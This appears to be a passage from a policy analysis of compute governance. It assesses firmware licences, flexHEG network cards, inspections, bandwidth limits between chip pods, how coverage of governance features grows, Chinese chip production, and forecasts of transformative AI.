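A firmware update affects a chip only if its owner installs it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Firmware can help to stop future shipments, but the owners of chips already smuggled have good reason to refuse an update, and nobody can force them to install it.

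A location check needs a connection, so a chip that never goes online can't prove where it is. The regulator learns only that the chip hasn't responded, and the chip keeps working. But a chip with a licence already in its firmware would stop when its allowance ran out, even if it stayed offline. The owner could load new licences without connecting the chip to the internet, but would have to apply for them.

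Physical attack is a more serious problem, because current AI chips were not built to resist an owner with laboratory equipment. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key that identifies a chip. The owner might then use that key on a machine in a permitted country to hide that the chip is in a forbidden one. They propose identifying chips by measurable differences in their hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Licences are also vulnerable, because an owner might tamper with the meter or the mechanism that halts the chip.

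How much this matters depends on whether an attack scales. Petrie is most worried about attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, such as loading altered firmware. Attacks that need expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip are less useful. If modifying one chip took a technician a day, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need 100 technicians for 100 working days, and any of them might talk or make a mistake. A state could afford that, and AI may also lower the cost by making attacks easier to find.

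Some failures would defeat the whole scheme at once. If someone stole the regulator's private key, they could make valid licences for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key is not enough. The manufacturer's key is just as sensitive, since whoever holds it can sign firmware that has no licence check. Even an honest manufacturer could sign a flawed version, and any chip not updated to a later version would remain open to attack indefinitely.

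A government that relies on firmware therefore relies on the manufacturer to write the update, keep its key safe and fix mistakes quickly. Petrie recommends independent testing and rewards for people who report flaws, because a manufacturer may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers. Each manufacturer also has to do this for its own chips, so an agreement with Nvidia does not cover chips that Google or Amazon designs.

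### Good enough for smuggling, but not for a treaty

Premise 2 is weakest when the goal is to catch smugglers, because investigators don't need to find every chip. Suppose a smuggler diverts 1,000 chips and fakes the location of 99% of them. The other ten still fail the check, and an inspector who follows them up may discover the whole operation. This works only if honest owners' chips rarely fail, since otherwise inspectors couldn't pick out the ten from the false alarms. BIS also needs enough staff to investigate, and Transformer describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Neither problem requires a new chip to solve.

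Firmware licences could also help a government restrain cloud companies under its own law, and imperfect protection may be enough for that. The government could stop the companies' chips in an emergency, though with a delay of days or weeks. A licence of Petrie's kind can't allow one use of a chip and forbid another, because it counts clock cycles, and a cycle spent training a dangerous model looks the same as one spent answering customers' questions.

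Proving to a rival state what a chip computed is much harder, and current firmware can't do it. An attestation can show that a genuine chip was running approved firmware, but not which model the owner trained. Even with more detailed reports, neither the United States nor China could safely rely on firmware alone to check the other's data centres. China would have to trust reports that depend on an American manufacturer's keys, and the US government might order that manufacturer to sign firmware that reports falsely. Chips in China would be in the hands of a state with the money and laboratories to attack them.

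A firmware licence might still make a later treaty quicker to implement. Petrie designed the licence files so that more secure chips could use the same format and approval process. A regulator that started with firmware would already have its keys, staff and procedures when those chips arrived. Petrie, citing CNAS, expected the chips to take two to four years.

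## The reply that added hardware and inspections can fill the gap

A treaty on AI training would need a way for rival states to verify what each other's chips computed, which firmware on current chips can't provide. The treaty wouldn't necessarily have to wait for new chips, though. Equipment attached to existing servers could supply some of the missing assurance, and inspections inside the data centres could supply more.

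Giving inspectors more access can partly replace new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors who are allowed to read the code running on a chip need no new device to classify it. If a country refuses to show its code, inspectors need devices that reveal less about it, and most of those are still years from use.

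### A network card that checks the work

Petrie and Aarne call their approach flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The retrofit they find most promising replaces the network card, which connects a server's AI chips to the rest of the data centre. The new card contains a guarantee processor, a small computer that checks the chips' work against agreed rules. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and much of that traffic passes through these cards.

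The card sees the data that enters and leaves the server. It can also read the AI chips' memory, recompute a small random sample of the results and compare them with what the owner declared. Chips in the same server or rack exchange data over faster links that bypass the card, so the card has to rely on the memory readings to check those exchanges. The readings pass through several other components before they reach the card, so a skilled attacker might be able to falsify them.

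The card can also keep data from unapproved chips by encrypting what it sends and giving the key only to cards on an approved list. A regulator could use this to confine a training run to 1,000 named chips, for example. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, compared with 11% for encrypting everything that moves in and out of the chip's memory.

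Together, the cards could count the operations in a training run. Each card would keep a separate count for every chip that contributed and send the list with the data. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes. A single running total would count some operations twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, the first chip would add the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000.

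A developer could still try to split a forbidden run into several permitted ones by feeding the results of each into the next as if they were fresh data. One remedy is to delay the use of outside data that nobody has audited. With a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, a developer would need ten runs and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

This only works if the owner can't rewire the server to bypass the card, so the enclosure surrounds the card, the AI chips and the connections between them. It also protects the card's secret keys. For verification, the enclosure only has to be tamper-evident, which could mean seals and round-the-clock cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but an owner would have to do so on a large share of the servers without the cameras or inspectors noticing.

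### Two to four years, if the card fits

Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment could happen within two to four years if integration is straightforward. If work began in January 2027, deployment would come between January 2029 and January 2031. The early date is 20 months before the fastest case for an integrated feature, but the late date is four months after it.

The development budget is modest, at $10 million to $100 million. Petrie and Aarne's staffing figures add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. More than a quarter of that would go to software that records which operations the chips perform and verifies the record. This software still needs significant research.

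Fitting the equipment into a working data centre may be harder than developing it. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting in an attacker's probe.

Repairs are another difficulty. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use figures from Meta to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a failure about once a month. Technicians would have to open the enclosure regularly, which would give the owner an excuse to tamper, or the rack would need spare chips so it could keep running with broken ones inside.

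The largest cloud companies also have their own network hardware and software, which they could replace only at a cost. Amazon already puts its own network cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, so a different card can work there. But Amazon did this for its own benefit, and a governance card would need the same cooperation from a company with less to gain. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow the chips if all their traffic passed through it.

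If integration proves too difficult, chip designers would have to build the feature into future products, and the lead time would again be that of a new chip.

### What inspectors can do without new technology

Inspections need far less preparation. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and checking their identity numbers in under a year if governments let them in. Inspectors could also install cameras to show whether anyone later adds, removes or alters a chip.

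In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) go further and consider it technically sufficient to put every AI chip in a monitored facility with inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, checks on the chips themselves and reruns of declared work. Some of those methods are unfinished, but the fallback needs no research. If the inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the operator switches them off, and the inspectors confirm that they stay off.

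Shutting chips down as a fallback makes a strict treaty verifiable much sooner than the chip timelines suggest, but it is expensive because those chips may be serving millions of customers or running critical services. Better devices would mainly let more of the chips stay on.

Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could find many more. But satellites become unreliable at detecting sites below about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden site of that size could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month. A guarantee processor would not help either, because nobody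 can attach one to a server they haven't found.

### Limiting the data that flows between chips

Scher and Thiergart propose a way for some data centres to keep generating text under a treaty that forbids large training runs. The chips would be divided into pods of 128, with full-speed connections within each pod and only a very slow connection to anything outside it. Networking equipment would limit the speed of the outside connection, and cameras and inspections would confirm that nobody had changed the limit. The inspectors would not need to see the owner's code or models. Scher and Thiergart rate the proposal as highly feasible, with a lead time of under two years.

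The limit works because a pod that generates text only has to send and receive text. In the usual method of large-scale training, each pod trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every step, the pods share their gradients, which are used to adjust each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

Scher and Thiergart illustrate the difference with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta:

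- **Training:** The model has 405 billion parameters, and the gradient for each takes two bytes, or about 810 gigabytes in all. A training step takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second.
- **Generating text:** A pod can read about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second and writes them more slowly. At 17 bits per token, it needs no more than 85 kilobytes per second.

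Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much data flow. But someone cheating would use a method that needs less. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could share gradients 100 times less often and compress them by another factor of 100, which lowers the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text but would slow even this reduced-communication training by a factor of about 100, so three months of training would take about 25 years.

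The limit has awkward side effects. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the pod would need a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Someone cheating could share gradients during those connections, but by then the pods would have trained separately for nearly 28,000 steps, and the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite tested no more than 500. Pods under the limit might also be unable to produce images or video.

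Inspectors would also have to look for hidden connections. A radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could carry several times the data that the low-bandwidth method needs. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

### How new training methods could get round the limit

The scheme has a safety margin of about 100 times, but further progress in distributed training, which uses groups of chips with slow links between them, could eliminate it. The estimate rests on experiments from 2023 and 2024. In one, a model with 150 million parameters learned well with 500 steps between exchanges, while a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than normal with 125 steps. Developers have since trained much larger models on chips spread around the world, including Covenant-72B in 2026, which has 72 billion parameters, still less than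 a fifth as many as Llama 405B.

Regulators could respond by tightening the limit. Text probably compresses to less than one bit per token, so a pod could manage with about 5 kilobytes per second instead of 85. That would widen the margin by a factor of 17.

A cheater could also reduce communication by giving each pod a different part of the model instead of a full copy. But Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods working this way under the original limit would process only 12.5 tokens per second. Even a hundredfold improvement would raise that to 1,250, compared with about 2.6 million in Meta's training run.

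A change in how developers train models would be harder to counter. Developers can have a model generate large amounts of text and then train on the best of it. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. If generating text uses most of the computing power, tightening the limit does little good, because the limit is designed to permit that work. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limit might then barely slow a training run. Better algorithms could eventually have the same effect by allowing a single pod to train a dangerous model.

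So a government could use such limits soon, but it would have to revise them often, and they might last only as long as the current way of training models.

### Prototypes and tests

Work on flexHEG appeared to have stalled by about the start of 2026, when no flexHEG project was active. Funders had given flexHEG projects around $4 million in November 2024, less than half of the lowest budget in Petrie and Aarne's plan. An early prototype worked in a demonstration that month, but little seems to have followed. A likely reason is that hardware security costs a lot to develop and brings in little revenue. A few start-ups, including TamperSec, were still developing enclosures for AI servers.

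Most of the newer evidence is about simpler devices that stay outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a test with a sensor clamped around the power supply of an Nvidia H200. The owner first declares what the chip will do, which in this test was either generating text or sitting idle. The verifier records the current during that work, and software later flags anything that looks different, without needing examples of forbidden training.

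Kimpson disguised training in five ways, and the software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained it. During a day of continuous monitoring, the software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among text generation, typically within three seconds. Earlier tests in 2026 used software that learned from examples of training. That software was 97% to 98% accurate on ordinary work, but detection fell as low as 43% for one unfamiliar disguise.

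These are good results, but they come from one chip and a small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these, since a large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, but nobody has shown this at scale. The recordings used to set up the software must also contain only permitted work. Kimpson found that if the owner secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the software may later miss hidden training with no sign that it is failing.

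Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for all data entering or leaving a data centre. For each group of data packets, the gateway computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and sends only the hash to the verifier. The verifier can later pick some hashes at random and ask the owner to produce the original data in a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand.

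Unlike guarantee processors, the gateway doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. Its optical splitters copy the light in a cable, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere. The team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but it has not built one. It estimates that, in the worst case, the owner of a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding the data in ordinary AI outputs.

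Many of the parts already exist. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that optical splitters are on sale in large numbers and that the German stock exchange uses fast devices to monitor its network traffic. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that proven technology is enough to build data centres with tightly restricted connections, although these are meant to protect models from theft by states. Verifying a treaty is harder because the data centre's owner is the suspect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* addresses this case, in which a state hides equipment inside its servers to send out data that bypasses the monitored cables.

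In July 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judged that attackers could probably get around devices of this kind until research made substantial progress. The work in 2026 is a start on that research. But no attacker with a state's resources has yet tried to defeat Kimpson's sensor or the gateway, and the estimates of two to four years still describe a planned project that nobody has fully funded.

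### Rivals have to open the door

Every option here requires a government to let outsiders into its data centres, but some require more access than others. Inspectors need to enter the building and leave cameras behind to count chips or check a limit on data flow. They can make reliable recordings for a current sensor only if they are sure what the chip is doing at the time, which may require seeing the code. A trusted facility needs both the code and the model to rerun a sample of the work.

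Governments may find the last of these very hard to accept. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could come to guard its AI code and models as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Inspectors could live on site and have little contact with their home country, but each side would still have to believe that nothing leaks. The START nuclear arms treaty offers a precedent, since it provided for continuous monitoring of certain sites.

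So inspections replace a technical delay with a political one. Engineers can estimate how long a network card will take, but nobody can estimate how long a US-China agreement on access will take. It might come quickly after a serious scare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which both led to fast cooperation between states. But a government that believes it is about to win the AI race may be least willing to admit its rival's inspectors.

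Some checks need less consent and no new technology. Intelligence agencies can watch a rival without permission, and whistleblowers may come forward. But the reliability of both depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

So for treaties, premise 2 is too strong as a claim about engineering. Existing chips could support useful verification by around 2029 if governments paid for the devices and let the inspectors in. But the verification works only while the parties stay in the treaty. A government that expels the inspectors can restore the fast connections between its pods, and the other side will know at once but can't stop the chips from running. To prevent that, the equipment would have to disable the chips when someone tampers with it, and that kind of protection is much further from being ready.

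## The reply that partial coverage and later chips still count

Protection that disables a chip when its owner tampers with it will probably require new hardware, and new chips start out as a small share of all chips in use. According to premise 4, a feature is of little use until most computing power comes from chips that have it. One reply is that computing power is growing so fast that chips with the feature will soon supply most of it. Another is that a smaller share is enough for some purposes, as long as it includes the right chips.

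### How fast coverage rises

Let B be the installed base on the day the first chips with the feature ship. If the installed base doubles every d months, it will be B × 2^(t/d) after t months. The original chips don't have the feature and, if nobody retires them, they still add up to B. Their share of the total is B divided by B × 2^(t/d), which is 2^(−t/d). If every chip added since then has the feature, the rest of the installed base is covered:

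coverage = 1 − 2^(−t/d)

Ignoring retirements makes little difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of computing power even if chips lasted forever. Counting retirements would raise coverage slightly, because the oldest chips tend to be retired first.

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, doubling every 10 months. At that rate, coverage would reach 50% after 10 months, 75% after 20 and 87.5% after 30.

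Newer figures cover more companies. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing power across all the major chip designers had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. But that average includes the 2023 surge after ChatGPT's release. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. This figure is for new chips only, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the installed base eventually grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also lists a November finding that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. So 9 months is probably the best current value for d.

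The table shows how many months after first shipment coverage would reach each level.

| Growth in computing power | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months (all major designers since 2022) | 7 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| Doubles every 9 months (latest estimate) | 9 | 18 | 27 | 30 |
| Doubles every 10 months (Nvidia, as of early 2025) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Doubles every 24 months (hypothetical) | 24 | 48 | 72 | 80 |
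| Spending on chips stops growing (hypothetical) | 15 | 35 | 60 | 68 |

If a one-year redesign begins in January 2027, the first chips ship in January 2028. With a 9-month doubling, coverage reaches 50% in October 2028, 75% in July 2029 and 90% in July 2030. If the redesign takes four years, each date is three years later. Premise 3 relies on a strict test, which is whether new chips have displaced old ones in frontier development. That happens 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch, when coverage is already 92% to 97% by the formula.

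Real launches are slower than the formula implies. By early 2025, about 30 months after the first H100s shipped, the H100's generation, Hopper, made up 77% of Nvidia's installed computing power. The formula gives 87.5% at 30 months and reaches 77% at 21, so Hopper was about nine months behind. This is probably because Nvidia switched generations gradually. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped only about 6,000 H100s in their first quarter, alongside 215,000 of the older A100s, and kept selling A100s until the end of 2023. A governance feature could spread just as gradually unless a law bans the sale of chips without it.

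Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows three to six months between a chip's sale and the day it is in use. Together, these delays could add a year or more to the figures in the table, so even in the fastest case coverage might not reach 50% until late 2029, which is still much sooner than full displacement.

### If growth slows or some chipmakers stay out

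Growth at this pace is expensive. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centres* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. There is some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

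In the last row of the table, spending stops growing on the day the first chips with the feature ship, but chips keep getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past. If computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year until then, 60% of the installed base would be less than a year old on that day. Coverage would pass 50% after about 15 months but take nearly six years to reach 90%. A slowdown would therefore delay policies that need nearly every chip much more than those that need half.

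Coverage also suffers if some manufacturers leave the feature out. If only 60% of new computing power carries it, the formula becomes:

coverage = 0.6 × (1 − 2^(−t/d))

If computing power doubles every 9 months, coverage reaches 30% after 9 months, 45% after 18 and 52.5% after 27. It never passes 60%, however fast computing power grows.

An agreement with Nvidia alone would have roughly this result. In January, Epoch AI attributed just over 60% of total computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. Google's share may be rising, since the total computing power of its chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. A government that wants 90% coverage therefore needs several companies to redesign their chips, and it may not reach that level until the slowest of them has done so.

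### The old chips don't go away

B cancels out of the formula, so coverage can rise while the old chips lose none of their computing power. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, each with as much computing power, on paper, as one Nvidia H100, according to Epoch AI. If the installed base grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 125 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, and none of it will have an integrated feature.

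When coverage reaches 90% in mid-2030, those 125 million H100-equivalents will still exist. That is more than 70 times the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Every nine months of delay doubles the number of ungoverned chips.

A high percentage of coverage can mislead when a policy forbids something that takes a fixed amount of computing power, because the old chips can still do as much as they ever could. The risk then depends on who owns those chips and whether anyone can make enough of them work together. The percentage is a good guide when a policy is about which developer is ahead, since a developer limited to old chips will fall behind rivals with new ones.

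### A case where 90% is enough

Suppose the United States requires a licence for any training run that needs a million H100-equivalents for three months. American companies and institutions have 100 million H100-equivalents, of which 90 million have the governance feature, including all those in large data centres. The other 10 million belong to universities, small cloud companies and other owners, none of which has more than 20,000.

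An owner with 20,000 chips has a fiftieth of what the run needs, so the run would take twelve and a half years. To finish in three months, the owner would have to recruit 49 others of the same size, keep the project secret and train over slow connections between their sites. The ungoverned chips together have ten times the computing power needed for the forbidden run, but it would be hard for anyone to use them for that run.

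This is a favourable example, but large data centres are likely to get the feature early. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The sites that can host the largest training runs are therefore mostly new, and companies tend to fill new sites with new chips. A few companies also own much of the hardware. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta roughly a tenth.

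Location also matters for export controls. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling counts only chips that physically enter China. It excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers use through the cloud, which US rules generally allow. As cloud companies in those countries buy new chips with governance features, the features could cover this use even if no chip inside China had them.

### A case where the last 10% defeats the purpose

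Suppose that the United States and China agree to ban training runs above a certain size, and that every chip outside China has a working governance feature but none inside China does. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. Worldwide coverage would then be about 90%, but the US government would learn nothing from the feature about what happens in Chinese data centres.

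Ten per cent is a lot of computing power. At the end of 2025, it would have been about 2 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. Some of these chips are in large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, all on chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run it lists, is 5 × 10^26 operations. The Inner Mongolia site could do that many in about six months if each H100-equivalent performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

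In practice, it would probably take longer, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will train on domestic chips, at extra cost, when they can't easily get Western ones. The food delivery company Meituan says it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

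If American companies doubled their computing power with new chips, worldwide coverage would rise to about 94%, but China's data centres would be no easier to check. A treaty would need either a feature on Huawei's own chips or inspectors at the sites where they run.

### What better algorithms let old chips do

Ungoverned chips become more useful as algorithms improve. In the American example, the small owner needed 150 months for the forbidden run. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, the owner would need 50 months after one year, about 17 after two, and less than six after three, at which point 90% coverage would no longer be enough.

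Companies with new chips would have the same algorithms and much more computing power, so a small chip owner would still be far behind the frontier. The governance feature would delay everyone else's access to a dangerous capability by a few years, which may be worthwhile if governments use the time to prepare.

Someone with a small share of the old, ungoverned chips may be able to adapt an existing model that they couldn't have trained from scratch. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Ansari cites research showing that fine-tuning a model, or training it further to adapt it, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it originally.

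Running a model is getting cheaper as well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, which accounts for only a factor of two. Much of the rest probably came from smaller models and better software, which also work on old chips.

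A feature that exists only on new chips is a weak way to control how people use models that are already public. It has a better chance of limiting the largest training runs, because these need more chips than most owners of old hardware can assemble.

### Data centres built during the boom

Companies may still be using data centres from the 2025 to 2030 building boom well into the 2030s, which is why Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready by 2027. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years.

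If this is right, a feature that misses the start of the boom can still be on most of the chips that companies use in the early 2030s. But how much a delay costs depends on what happens to growth. Suppose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030, and compare a feature that first ships in January 2029 with one that first ships in January 2031:

- **If growth continues at the same rate**, coverage at the end of 2032 is 97% with the early start and 84% with the late one.
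- **If spending stops growing at the end of 2030**, coverage at the end of 2032 is 94% with the early start and 64% with the late one.

The two-year delay reduces coverage by 13 percentage points if growth continues and by 30 if spending levels off. After a slowdown, companies replace fewer of their chips, so features already on those chips stay widespread and new ones take a long time to spread. Nobody knows when the boom will end, so governments have a reason to start early even if they expect transformative AI to come late.

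High coverage in 2032 is worth little, though, if premise 5 is true.

### How long a few companies will control production

As Ansari warns, governments can count on getting a feature onto later chips only while a few firms dominate chipmaking. As of 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors.

China is the country most likely to end that dominance, and the assessments that Ansari cites differ on how close it is. One describes Chinese chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another describes China's domestic chips as coming close to matching recent Western designs.

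The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that China is far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Even Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has only about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is still only 6%. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, so the national total is somewhat higher.

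Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Only about 240,000 of its chips this year use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The others use slower memory or foreign parts that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

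After that, the outlook is less certain. China's memory production is growing quickly, and on optimistic assumptions Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but it would equal most of the computing power the world had at the end of 2025. The United States could not require governance features in any of those chips. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which could partly make up for its lack of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

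Huawei is unlikely to weaken American leverage over most of the world's new chips before 2030. It has too few chips to replace Nvidia as a supplier to other countries, even if a mandatory feature gave buyers a reason to switch. American leverage over chips inside China is already much weaker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused.

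More exports could restore some of that leverage, but they would also increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The H200 is an existing design, so these chips could carry a firmware measure but not a new integrated feature.

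Ansari's pessimistic estimate is that a few firms will dominate chipmaking only until around 2032. If chips with the feature first ship in January 2028, the formula puts coverage at about 97% by January 2032. If they first ship in January 2031, coverage reaches only 60% by then. Even 97% coverage could fall quickly once the firms' dominance ends. If only 60% of new chips carried the feature from January 2032 and computing power kept doubling every nine months, coverage would drop to about 79% by October.

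## How soon transformative AI is expected

Chips with a new governance feature could supply half of the world's AI computing power in late 2028 at the earliest. Whether that is too late depends on when transformative AI arrives, which according to premise 1 will probably be around 2027 to 2030. Forecasts made in 2026 range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

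### The main forecasts

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its best-known work is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. The group's latest forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dates from 10 November and covers two milestones:

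- **Superhuman AI researcher:** A company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the best human researchers with no AI. All the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters put the chance of this before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

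Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey run from 20 April to 11 May, gives a much later date. It asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

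These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they make it look nearer than the panel thinks it is. Multiplying each probability by 80% puts the median expert's estimate at roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November (*"I was seriously wrong"*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

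| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Reported November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
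| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |

### Different milestones and a real disagreement

The same panel forecast an easier milestone, AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert expects this by 2030, 20 years before AGI, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. A superhuman AI researcher is probably between the two milestones in difficulty, so a panellist could expect one in the 2030s and still not expect AGI until 2050.

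But the panel and the AI Futures Project also disagree about nearly identical milestones. Top-expert-dominating AI must beat the best experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. Someone who gives top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 should expect AGI as the panel defines it soon afterwards, even allowing a year or two for costs to fall and for most panellists to agree. The panel's medians are about two decades later.

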